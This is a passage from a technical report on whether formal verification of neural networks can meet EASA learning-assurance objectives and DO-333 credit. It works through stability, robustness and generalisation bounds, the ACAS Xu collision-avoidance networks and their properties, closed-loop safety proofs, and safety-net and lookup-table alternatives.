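LM-11 concerns whether retraining under slightly different conditions would produce a similar network. EASA lists differences such as individual data points, noise, labelling errors, random starting weights and the settings of the training algorithm. A proof about one trained network doesn't help meet this objective, because it doesn't cover the other networks that training might have produced.

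For a very simple learning algorithm, the analysis could itself be a proof. If an algorithm learns the average of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, replacing one value changes the average by at most 0.001. Training a deep network involves thousands of steps, each depending on the one before, and has no comparably simple bound that is also useful. The MLEAP Consortium rates formal methods as unsuitable for this property because the training algorithm is probably still too large to analyse.

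That rating seems to conflict with EASA's announcement of ForMuLA, which includes the stability of the learning algorithm among the objectives that the project addressed. One way to give formal methods a modest role would be to train several networks on slightly altered data and then compare them. A verification tool might prove that the estimates of two such networks, $f$ and $g$, never differ by more than five hours:

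$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le 5 \quad \text{for all } x \in X.$$

This covers every input in $X$, which a comparison on test data can't do. But it applies only to those two networks, and a third training run could produce a very different network. The applicant would need a statistical argument about the range of possible training runs, with the proofs as supporting evidence.

### Stability over the whole ODD (LM-12)

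For a network that outputs a number, a strict version of LM-12 would require that

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ in the ODD with } \lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

A local proof fixes $x'$ at one point and lets only $x$ vary. To cover the whole ODD with local proofs, engineers would have to fill the scaled input cube with boxes that extend 0.05 on either side of their centres. The table shows how long the proofs would take at one second per box.

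| Inputs | Boxes | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 5, as in ACAS Xu | $10^5$ | 28 hours |
| 9 | $10^9$ | 32 years |
| 400, as in the smallest Collins remaining-life network | $10^{400}$ | Impossible |
| 3,072, as in a small colour image | $10^{3072}$ | Impossible |

With a thousand processors, the nine-input case would take about 12 days. But every extra input multiplies the work by ten, so faster computers and tools allow only a few more inputs.

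If the engineers do cover the cube, they can combine the local proofs into a global one with a looser tolerance. Suppose they have proved that the output anywhere in a box differs by at most $\delta$ from the output at its centre. Two inputs within 0.05 of each other are either in the same box or in two boxes that touch. A path can go from one input to the centre of its box, then to a point that both boxes share, then to the other centre, and finally to the other input. The output changes by at most $\delta$ on each of the four steps, so the outputs for the two inputs differ by at most $4\delta$. If the requirement allows a change of eight hours, the engineers need to prove a limit of two hours in each box.

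Engineers can prove stability without a fixed grid. A tool can use large boxes where the network's output is nearly flat and smaller ones elsewhere. Engineers can also give the tool two copies of the network, with inputs $x$ and $x'$, and have it search the whole ODD for a pair of nearby inputs whose outputs differ by more than $\delta$. This replaces many small problems with one problem with twice as many inputs and ReLUs, which the tool may not be able to solve.

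A quicker method uses only the weights to limit how much the output can change. Engineers can add up the absolute weights in each row of a layer's matrix, take the largest sum, and multiply these numbers over all the layers. The resulting limit holds for every input, so no grid is needed. In the earlier network that computes $y = |x_1 - x_2|$, changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ changes $y$ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Both layers give 2, so the method guarantees only a limit of $4\varepsilon$, twice the true one. With ten layers that each give 2, the limit is $1{,}024\varepsilon$, which is probably too loose to be useful.

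None of these methods can show that a classifier is stable everywhere, because its output has to change at decision boundaries. The stability requirement would have to exempt inputs close to a boundary, and the applicant would need to justify the size of this exemption to the safety assessors.

Some simple systems don't need a proof, because a computer can check every possible input. Cofer suggests quantising the inputs, which means rounding them to a limited set of values before they reach the network. With five inputs and 100 permitted values for each, there are $10^{10}$ combinations. A computer that runs the network a million times per second could check them all in about three hours. With nine inputs, the same check would take roughly 32,000 years. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concerns the related goal of showing that a network makes the intended choice at every point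 of a complete grid. It says that formal verification can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that researchers haven't applied it to this goal.

It isn't clear how completely an applicant would have to cover the ODD. The objective refers to the whole ODD, and under LM-16 the applicant must confirm that the stability checks covered it. But the anticipated means of compliance for LM-12 consists of "verification cases". These include ordinary inputs as well as edge and corner cases, in which one or more ODD parameters have rare values. A set of cases can't include every point, so EASA seems prepared to accept a well-chosen sample.

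If so, local proofs are more useful than the table suggests. A test checks one disturbance of an input, whereas a local proof checks every disturbance of that input up to a given size. The applicant could submit a few thousand such proofs in place of stability tests and satisfy LM-12 in the way EASA anticipates. But the coverage claim would depend on how well the chosen inputs represent the ODD, for which the proofs provide no evidence.

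LM-16 also has a much weaker coverage requirement for performance, where the applicant has to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Nine parameters, each divided into ten ranges, give 36 pairs of parameters and 3,600 combinations of two ranges. A few hundred well-chosen tests can include all 3,600 combinations, although the full grid has a billion boxes. EASA didn't use this wording for stability, which suggests that it wants more thorough coverage there, but it doesn't specify how much more.

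### Adverse conditions (LM-13)

EASA mentions formal methods under LM-13 rather than LM-12, although the usual local proofs fit LM-12 better. It calls formal methods a "promising" means of compliance but adds that, in the current state of research, they appear to be "limited to local evaluations". Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) describe EASA's earlier guidance as advocating formal methods as a means of compliance. The wording in Issue 2 is more cautious, at least for LM-13.

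How useful a proof is here depends on whether engineers can describe the adverse condition as a set of inputs. They can often do this for sensor faults, but it is much harder to describe fog as a set of camera images. For a sensor fault on the bearing, they might let one vibration reading take any value the sensor can send, while the other readings stay in their normal ranges. The set $X$ is then a box that is long in one direction, and a tool can try to prove that the network never predicts more than, say, 500 hours of remaining life for a badly worn bearing. A proof would be direct evidence of robustness to that fault.

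EASA also wants tests on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the developers used for training. A proof over a box covers every combination of the permitted values, including combinations that nobody collected or thought of. But some of these combinations may be physically impossible. For example, a tool might find a violation at a high vibration reading and zero shaft speed. The engineers would then have to exclude that combination from $X$ and justify the exclusion, or retrain the network to handle an input that it will never receive.

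The use of formal methods that EASA describes in most detail is finding adversarial test cases. A mixed-integer solver searches for an input that makes the network fail, and the developers add this input to the training data and retrain the network. The search produces a counterexample rather than a proof, so it shows only that the old network had a fault. Retraining changes the weights, so the engineers have to redo any earlier proofs for the new network.

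### Generalisation bounds (LM-14)

Under LM-04, the applicant provides a bound on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the network's error during development and its expected error in operation. Under LM-14, the applicant checks this bound against the test data. The bounds EASA describes are statistical, and have the form

$$P(\text{gap} < t) > 1 - p,$$

where $t$ is the largest acceptable gap and $p$ is the acceptable probability that the claim is wrong.

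One bound that EASA quotes depends on the VC dimension $d$, a measure of how many different functions a type of model can represent. With $N$ training examples, it is

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/p)}{N}}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 13,000, $p$ is 1% and the developers have a million examples. The formula then guarantees only that the gap is below 0.26, so a network that is wrong on 1% of the training data could be wrong up to 27% of the time in service. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the developers would need about 1.6 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks, unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

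Bounds from a separate test set avoid this problem because they don't depend on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 independent test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. The examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, and a proof about the network contains no information about that distribution.

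The MLEAP Consortium also tried several generalisation bounds on aviation tasks. The bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones.

There may be a formal alternative. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a method from Collins that aims to bound the generalisation error with mathematical guarantees instead of confidence levels. A simple argument shows how a bound of this kind could work. Let $g(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$, and let $x_i$ be a nearby example for which the developers know it. Then

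$$|f(x) - g(x)| \;\le\; |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - g(x_i)| + |g(x_i) - g(x)|.$$

The first term on the right is the change in the network's output, which a local robustness proof can limit. The second is the network's error on the example, which the developers can measure. The third is the change in the correct answer, which the developers need expert knowledge to limit. If the three terms are at most 5, 3 and 4 hours, the network's error near the example is at most 12 hours.

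EASA describes a bound on the average error, whereas this one limits the worst error, so EASA would have to agree to accept it under LM-04. Test data would still be useful for LM-14, since a single error of more than 12 hours near the example would show that one of the limits was wrong. The limit on $g$ would most likely be the wrong one, because nobody has proved it. The missing proof is less of a problem if the network replaces an existing algorithm, because the engineers can then compute $g$ wherever they want.

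### The inference model (IMP-09 and IMP-10)

IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat LM-12 and LM-13 for the inference model. EASA uses almost the same words for IMP-09 as for LM-12. For IMP-10, it leaves out the adversarial test cases and the remark about formal methods, and gives no reason.

An applicant can prove stability again for the inference model, or reuse the earlier proof with a bound on how much the conversion changes the output. For example, suppose the trained model's output changes by at most four hours within a neighbourhood, and the conversion changes the output by at most half an hour at any point there. The inference model's output then changes by at most five hours, because the conversion can add half an hour at each of the two inputs being compared. If the requirement allows only four and a half hours, the applicant doesn't have a proof for IMP-09, even though the trained model passed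 LM-12.

The bound on the conversion falls under IMP-06, which covers property preservation. EASA gives formal methods a stronger role there because it expects specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary.

### What ForMuLA did

ForMuLA is the most direct attempt so far to connect proofs with these objectives. EASA and Collins published its report in April 2023. ForMuLA centres on a deep convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at many positions in its input. The network estimates the remaining life of bearings for maintenance on the ground, but Ladner and colleagues note that a similar function could also inform pilots about component health during flight.

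Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe the method. They expressed requirements such as stability and monotonicity as mathematical properties. Stability has the same meaning here as in LM-12, while monotonicity concerns the direction of a change. If a reading rises as a bearing wears out, for example, the estimated life shouldn't rise with it. A local version for reading $j$ at a point $x_0$ could be

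$$f(x) \le f(x_0) \quad \text{whenever } x_j \text{ is up to 20\% above its value in } x_0 \text{ and the other inputs are unchanged.}$$

This property compares each estimate only with the starting one, so it can hold even if the estimate rises as the bearing gets worse. Suppose the estimate is 200 hours at $x_0$, 150 hours when the reading is 5% higher, and 190 hours when it is 10% higher. The property holds, although the estimate rose by 40 hours between the last two readings. To rule this out, engineers have to compare every pair of readings in the range.

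Monotonicity belongs under LM-10, as a requirement on the network's intended behaviour, rather than under stability or robustness. Local robustness proofs can't establish it, since they limit the size of a change in the output but not its direction.

Kirov and colleagues wanted these properties to hold globally, but existing tools couldn't check that efficiently, so they replaced each global property with a set of local ones centred on the points of the test dataset. They encoded the local properties as linear constraints and checked them by combining abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulation, which can find an input that violates it.

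The main weakness of this evidence for LM-12 is that it replaces global properties with local ones. The proofs cover the neighbourhoods of the test points, and they support claims about the rest of the ODD only to the extent that these points are representative. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge that they had not derived bounds on the error this approximation introduces, and left that for future work. Without such a bound, an applicant relies on a statistical argument to connect the proofs to the ODD.

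ForMuLA's assessments of stability, robustness and intended behaviour correspond most closely to LM-12, LM-13 and LM-10. The project also checked data quality, but Cofer's outline shows that it used statistical methods to do so. Cofer says the project proposed formal methods as anticipated means of compliance for a set of objectives "validated by EASA". This is a strong endorsement from one of the project's partners, but agreeing that a method suits an objective is different from accepting a particular proof for a product.

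EASA concluded in 2023 that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger networks. They have since improved considerably for this application, and several now solve every competition problem for the three Collins networks, which, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, differ in number of filters and input size. But these problems include local properties for only a sample of inputs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) mentions a script that generates the problems from an adjustable random seed. Tools can now settle local problems for networks of this size, but those problems are still as far from covering the whole ODD as they were in 2023.

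### What MLEAP and ISO/IEC 24029-2 add

The MLEAP Consortium built on ForMuLA's results and examined a wider range of methods. Its three aviation tasks were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and using ACAS Xu to avoid collisions. It rated formal methods as suitable for checking the stability of both the trained model and the inference model, which supports their use for LM-12 and IMP-09. For robustness, it thought they could help explore corner cases when combined with statistical methods.

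The consortium considered formal methods the only suitable choice for reachability, because reachability requires strong guarantees that sampling can't give. It rated them poorly suited to measuring bias and variance, which are statistical properties of a model's errors. These ratings agree with the table at the start of this section, but the consortium labelled them "a priori", so they are expert judgements about types of method rather than experimental results.

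The consortium found that most tools were still academic, that only a few industrial products were starting to appear, and that few tools could overcome the problems of scale. Like EASA, it concluded that most of the properties engineers can verify are local, but it made an exception for systems with few enough inputs to allow some global verification. ACAS Xu is an obvious candidate. The consortium recommended combining methods, using statistical tests to cover as much of the input space as possible and proofs to give stronger guarantees in selected parts of it.

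Numalis had a commercial interest in these conclusions. In the MLEAP Consortium's project slides, the company advertises software for measuring robustness and describes itself as an editor of an ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness. Still, the report plainly states the limits of formal methods, and EASA reached similar conclusions about scale in its own paper.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It gives applicants a recognised methodology to cite when they explain how they carried out a proof, which EASA's concept paper does not provide. Applicants still need to relate its terms to EASA's objectives, because evidence of "robustness" in the ISO/IEC sense could belong under LM-12, LM-13 or both. Because it isn't an aviation standard, an applicant who follows it also needs the authority to accept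 the result.

The standard also can't supply the numbers for a particular aircraft. Under LM-02, EASA leaves applicants to define acceptable levels of stability and robustness, and expects the disturbances in a stability check to be representative of the ODD. For the bearing network, $\varepsilon$ would have to come from the accuracy of the installed vibration sensors, and $\delta$ from the largest error in remaining life that the maintenance schedule allows. If the sensors can be wrong by 5%, a proof that covers disturbances only up to 1% would be correct but wouldn't satisfy LM-12.

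## Where the property to be proved comes from

People choose the property that a verification tool tries to prove. The tool can prove that an estimate of a bearing's remaining life changes by at most two hours when the sensor readings are slightly wrong, but people have to decide whether two hours is the right limit. Premises 3 and 6 of the argument for DO-333 credit depend on such decisions. Premise 3 is that the proved properties express the network's requirements, and premise 6 is that they are complete enough to exclude unintended behaviour.

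### Four sources of a property

In a conventional project, the property to be proved starts as a requirement written in English, and a reviewer compares the formal version with the original. Properties of neural networks come from more varied sources, and some are not based on any requirement.

Engineers can still start from a system requirement, such as keeping two aircraft at least 500 feet apart. A formal statement of that requirement counts as a formalised requirement in DO-333's sense if reviewers agree that it conservatively represents the original. But the network only turns one list of numbers into another, so somebody has to work out which outputs keep the aircraft apart.

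Physical knowledge can also supply a property. For example, a bearing that vibrates more shouldn't have a longer life left. ForMuLA checked this kind of monotonicity. This fact about bearings becomes a requirement on the software only if the applicant adopts it. It would usually be a derived requirement, which the safety assessors have to review.

If the network replaces an existing table or algorithm, engineers can require it to give the same answers. This counts as a formalised requirement as long as the authority accepts the older version as correct.

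In many robustness proofs, an analyst picks a radius, perhaps because a benchmark uses it, and asks whether the output changes by no more than a set tolerance for every input within that distance of a test input. The result is only a check of the network's behavior near that test input, unless the radius and tolerance come from the sensors and safety needs of a particular aircraft.

| Source | Example | Formalised requirement? | Can it define the whole function? |
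|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Keep aircraft 500 feet apart | Yes, after refinement and review | Only if engineers refine it for every input |
| Physical law or trend | More vibration never means a longer life | Only if the applicant adopts it | No |
| Reference table or algorithm | Give the same advisory as the table | Yes, if the authority accepts the reference | Yes, wherever the reference gives an answer |
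| Radius chosen by an analyst | Same output within 0.05 of a test input | No, unless a requirement fixes the radius | No |

Monotonicity and robustness can't define a function because they only compare the network's outputs with each other. A network that always gives the same output satisfies both. Kaulen and colleagues report that Collins proposed its remaining-life benchmark partly because assessing correctness and robustness is a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. An applicant also needs properties that relate the estimated remaining life to the state of the bearing.

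### The ACAS Xu table and its networks

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, has the most thoroughly studied specification of any aviation network. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a series of decisions under uncertainty, computed the expected cost of every advisory in advance, and stored the results in large tables. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

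Seven quantities describe the situation: the distance and direction to the intruder ($\rho$ and $\theta$), its heading relative to the drone's ($\psi$), the speeds of the two aircraft ($v_{own}$ and $v_{int}$), the time until they lose vertical separation ($\tau$) and the previous advisory. The five advisories are clear of conflict, which requires no action, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

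According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), the grid has 41 distances, 39 values for each angle, 12 for each speed and 10 for $\tau$, which makes about 90 million states. There are five tables of this size, one for each previous advisory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* puts the memory needed at 4 GiB or more, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB.

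To save memory, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the costs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that became a standard benchmark. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of $\tau$ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the five remaining inputs, has 300 ReLUs, and outputs a score for each advisory. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB.

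### What the ten published properties cover

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. Property 3 applies to 42 of the networks and concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. If

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{own} \ge 980,\quad v_{int} \ge 960,$$

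then "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Property 5 applies to a single network, for aircraft at the same altitude with no previous turn advisory. If

$$250 \le \rho \le 400,\quad 0.2 \le \theta \le 0.4,\quad -\pi \le \psi \le -\pi + 0.005,$$
$$100 \le v_{own} \le 400,\quad 0 \le v_{int} \le 400,$$

then "strong right" must have the lowest score.

Reluplex proved properties 3 and 5, but neither proof shows that the drone avoids a collision. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. In property 5, the aircraft are at the same altitude and already less than 500 feet apart, which counts as a near mid-air collision in later studies of these networks. Some other properties concern earlier moments. Property 9, for example, requires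 a strong left turn when a slow intruder is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away.

The next table compares each property's input region with the full range of inputs for one network. The shares follow from the published limits.

| Property | Networks | Share of each network's inputs | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1 in 5,000 | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 |
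| 2 | 36 | 1 in 5,000 | "Clear of conflict" not the worst | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 | 42 | 1 in 40 million | "Clear of conflict" not the best | Proved |
| 4 | 42 | None by volume, as it fixes $\psi$ at 0 | "Clear of conflict" not the best | Proved |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 180 million | Strong right | Proved |
| 6 | 1 | 1 in 2,000 | Clear of conflict | Proved |
| 7 | 1 | All | No strong turn | Timeout |
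| 8 | 1 | 1 in 900 | Clear of conflict or weak left | Violated |
| 9 | 1 | 1 in 32 million | Strong left | Proved |
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 29,000 | Clear of conflict | Proved |

Apart from property 7, the properties apply to about 0.02% of the 45 networks' combined input volume. Volume is a crude measure, since a small region can contain the most dangerous encounters. But even where the properties apply, only four of the ten specify a single correct advisory, and those four concern three networks. For the other 42 networks, the properties don't determine the correct advisory for any input.

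Better tools don't help with this, because they can only prove the properties that engineers write. These ten properties would fail DO-333's completeness check, so proving all of them couldn't replace structural coverage.

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" not be the worst choice when an intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Katz and colleagues report that 35 networks violated this property but that their behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may continue the turn even though the intruder is distant. The property was therefore wrong. In a certification project, a violated requirement is a defect until somebody changes the software or the requirement, and changing the requirement means another review.

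Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the original tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the tables at 92% to 99% of the points where the advisory is "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where it is a turn. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one. Still, networks can satisfy most of the published properties and often differ from the table when the drone has to turn.

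### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties covers a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks keep the aircraft apart for a whole encounter. They define a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation.

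The method works backwards from collisions. It divides all the collision states into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, runs the networks on a grid of those earlier states, and keeps the ones where the advisory would have led to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier states remain, which proves that set of collisions unreachable, or until it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

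The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The grid rounds the inputs, so Bak and Tran replayed the cases on the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one case a fast intruder approaches a slow drone, which starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but can't get clear in time. In another the drone is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks turn it back. Property 3 wouldn't exclude this kind of failure even if it applied there, because it requires a turn but not a safe one.

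A third collision develops over 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder passes from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. These two values describe the same direction, directly behind the drone, but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. An engineer could require the advisory to be the same for both values, but none of the ten properties includes this requirement.

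Random testing is unlikely to find some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number developers had used to evaluate the original networks. At constant relative altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When relative altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

### What a closed-loop proof assumes

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system:

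- The drone follows every advisory exactly and at once, with no delay from a remote pilot.
- The sensors measure everything perfectly.
- The drone flies at constant speed and turns at exactly the advised rate, while the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

These assumptions make the collisions more convincing, because the networks fail even under ideal conditions, but they make a proof of safety less convincing. For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. An applicant using this proof would have to justify each assumption under DO-333, and a pilot who reacts after five seconds would violate the first.

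The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so a near collision could begin and end between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

Other work on the same networks had a better outcome. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) studied the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude, including the switching between them. They proved the drone safe in every scenario they proposed, with some uncertainty about its starting position. This doesn't contradict Bak and Tran's result, because Bak and Tran searched the full range of speeds and directions. But an applicant who chooses the scenarios can get a favourable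 result for an unsafe system. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed the closed-loop problem as a shared benchmark, which would at least make the scenarios public.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues made the opposite assumption, that the intruder is trying to hit the other aircraft. They divided the possible states of their simplified game into 23.2 million cubes and identified 185,000 critical ones, in which the aircraft under threat stays safe only if it makes the right choice immediately. A solver proved that their small network chooses correctly in 21,400 of the critical cubes, or about 12%, and found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters reached a critical cube, so tests based on typical encounters would mostly cover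 states where the choice hardly matters.

### Deriving the property from a safety proof

Engineers can avoid choosing scenarios by working out which outputs are safe in every state and then proving that the network always picks one of them. A car following another illustrates this. Let $p$ be the gap between them, $v$ the speed at which it closes and $B$ the strongest braking available. The car can still stop in time if

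$$p \ge \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

With $v = 20$ metres per second and $B = 5$ metres per second squared, stopping takes 40 metres. If the controller acts once a second, the car may coast at a gap of 70 metres, because 50 metres will remain. At 55 metres it has to brake, since coasting would leave only 35. The property to be proved is that, from every state satisfying the inequality, the acceleration the network outputs leads to another such state. The inequality then describes an invariant set, so the cars do not collide, however long the trip.

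In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) automate the conversion of a control envelope, a set of permitted actions already proved safe for the physical model, into an input-output property that a verification tool can check on the network alone. The resulting guarantee has no time limit. On a vertical collision avoidance benchmark, they proved the network safe in some scenarios and, for the unsafe ones, listed every region of states where it violates the property.

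This is the best available route from a system requirement to a property of a network, because a reviewer can follow the justification for each step. It also helps with premise 6. The envelope covers every state from which safety is still possible and excludes every action not proved safe, so a network that stays inside it can't cause a collision in the modelled system. But the envelope doesn't define the whole function. A car that always brakes as hard as possible satisfies the property, and so might a drone that turns away from everything. To pass DO-333's completeness check, the applicant would need further requirements for useful behaviour, or an agreement with the authority that excluding the hazard is enough.

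The envelope is also only as accurate as its physical model. If the road is wet and $B$ is really 3, the car needs 67 metres to stop.

### A collision avoidance network without a table

In 2023, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou to analyse Boeing's collision avoidance network. Its developers had no table for it to reproduce and trained it by reinforcement learning in simulated encounters, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft. The network has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, and its output sets a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second. Boeing had already tested it in flight with two light aircraft.

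Liu, Cofer and Osipychev had to write the properties themselves. One, taken from the separation requirement, is that the distance between the aircraft must not shrink when they are exactly 2,000 metres apart. For aircraft at equal speeds, they used geometry to turn this into a linear condition on the network's output, a form Marabou can handle. They then considered only relative headings within 3 degrees of zero, where one second of turning decides whether the distance shrinks. They sampled directions to the intruder from 0 to 180 degrees and found a violation in every direction they sampled, which is the unintended behaviour that Cofer reported.

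Liu, Cofer and Osipychev also wrote down what the aircraft should do in six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach or an intruder overtaking from behind. Marabou proved only one of these six properties, the one for an intruder flying alongside in the same direction. They suspected that the training simulations had rarely produced the other critical encounters.

Even the successful proof holds only for selected values of one angle. The eight inputs depend on each other, because one distance equals another multiplied by the sine of that angle. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so each analysis used a fixed value for the angle.

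The two kinds of property would have different standing in a certification project. The 2,000-metre condition follows from a separation requirement and geometry, so it could serve as a formalised requirement. The six expectations are sensible but rest on the engineers' judgement of good flying. They resemble property 2 of ACAS Xu, and a violation might lead the team to change the expectation. Neither kind gives a complete specification. The study is strong evidence that proof tools find dangerous behaviour that training and flight tests missed, which is useful even if the applicant can't claim credit for a proof.

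### The table as a complete specification

For ACAS Xu, the requirement could be that the network match the lookup table. Engineers would then not have to invent properties, because the table already gives an advisory for every state on its grid, and authorities have recognised the tables through an industry standard.

The original networks clearly fail this requirement. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore proposed a hybrid design that keeps part of the table. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. For each box $b$, they try to prove that

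$$\{\text{the network's advisories anywhere in } b\} \subseteq \{\text{the table's advisories at the corners of } b\}.$$

If the proof succeeds, the aircraft can use the network in that box. If it fails, the system stores the table's entries for the box in a "safety net". In flight, a small conventional program checks which box the aircraft is in and uses either the network or the stored entries.

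To keep the problem manageable, they considered only aircraft at the same altitude and fixed their speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. That left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. A fast bound-propagation tool settled most of the boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers took another two or three days to settle the rest. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the networks in the best versions took up 122 to 218 MB, while the stored entries took up only 39 to 162 kB.

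This is a real use of formal proof against a recognised specification, and it also covers all the inputs between the grid points. The specification is looser there, because where the corners of a box have different advisories, the network may choose any of them. A follow-up paper, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022), sets out a full certification argument for the hybrid design. Gabreau and colleagues based the argument on the draft industry standard of the time and warned that the interpretation was their own.

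*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* replaces the proofs with exhaustive testing. It uses simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems, runs the networks on every grid point and stores each point where the advisory is wrong.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
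| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The combined system gives the table's advisory at every grid point, however badly the networks perform, because a worse network only means more corrections to store. The paper claims that this satisfies many of EASA's objectives. The claim is strongest for LM-10, on meeting requirements, since the table is the requirement and the test covers all of it. For LM-04, the paper argues that the generalisation gap is zero, which holds only because the system processes no inputs outside the grid points.

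The test against the table is weaker evidence for LM-12, which covers stability. In flight, the system rounds the real situation to the nearest grid point. In the horizontal system, neighbouring directions are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder 10,000 feet away by almost 800 feet. A small sensor error can also move the input to the next grid point and change the advisory. Engineers would have to compare neighbouring table entries to find where this happens, and the test doesn't do that.

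The sources differ on what the original system does between grid points. Boniol and colleagues write that it uses the nearest grid point, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes interpolation between the costs at neighbouring points. The two rules can give different advisories from the same table. A table is therefore a complete specification only with a rule for inputs between its entries, and a proof or test against it has to use the same rule.

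The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real ones. The horizontal version fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, although the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, about 1,013 feet per second. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* estimates that covering the full range of speeds would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network, about 20,000 times as many as the simplified version. The paper presents its results as a demonstration of the method.

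### Whether the network only saves memory

If a network has to match a table everywhere, it can't do anything that the table doesn't. Cofer says machine learning is "not necessary" for ACAS Xu and similar simple functions, but saves memory or computing time. An applicant then takes on the whole learning assurance process to compress the table, and has to show that this is better than compressing it in some other way.

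For the simplified systems, the safety net takes more memory than a plain list of the advisory at every grid point. The horizontal tables have about 2.2 million grid points, so at one byte per advisory the list would take 2.1 MiB, less than half the safety net's 4.76 MiB. For the vertical system, the list would take 35 MiB and the safety net takes 223 MiB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* estimates that more compact storage could reduce that safety net to about 20 MiB, but storing each advisory in half a byte would reduce the list to 17 MiB. The list would behave identically, because the safety net rounds every input to a grid point and returns only an advisory. The paper reports large savings because it compares the safety nets with the 4 GiB needed for the real ACAS Xu table, which covers more states and stores a score for every advisory.

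Compression matters more at full scale, but there are also alternatives to a network there. Boniol and colleagues converted the real ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the input. Large regions of the table have the same advisory, so many paths through the flowchart can share their later questions. One diagram represents the advisories of a table with 90 million states in about 484,000 nodes. It reproduces the advisory at every grid point, and engineers can check properties on it exactly, without the approximations that networks need. Building it also involves no training, so an applicant could use DO-178C and DO-333 without first settling how they apply to weights.

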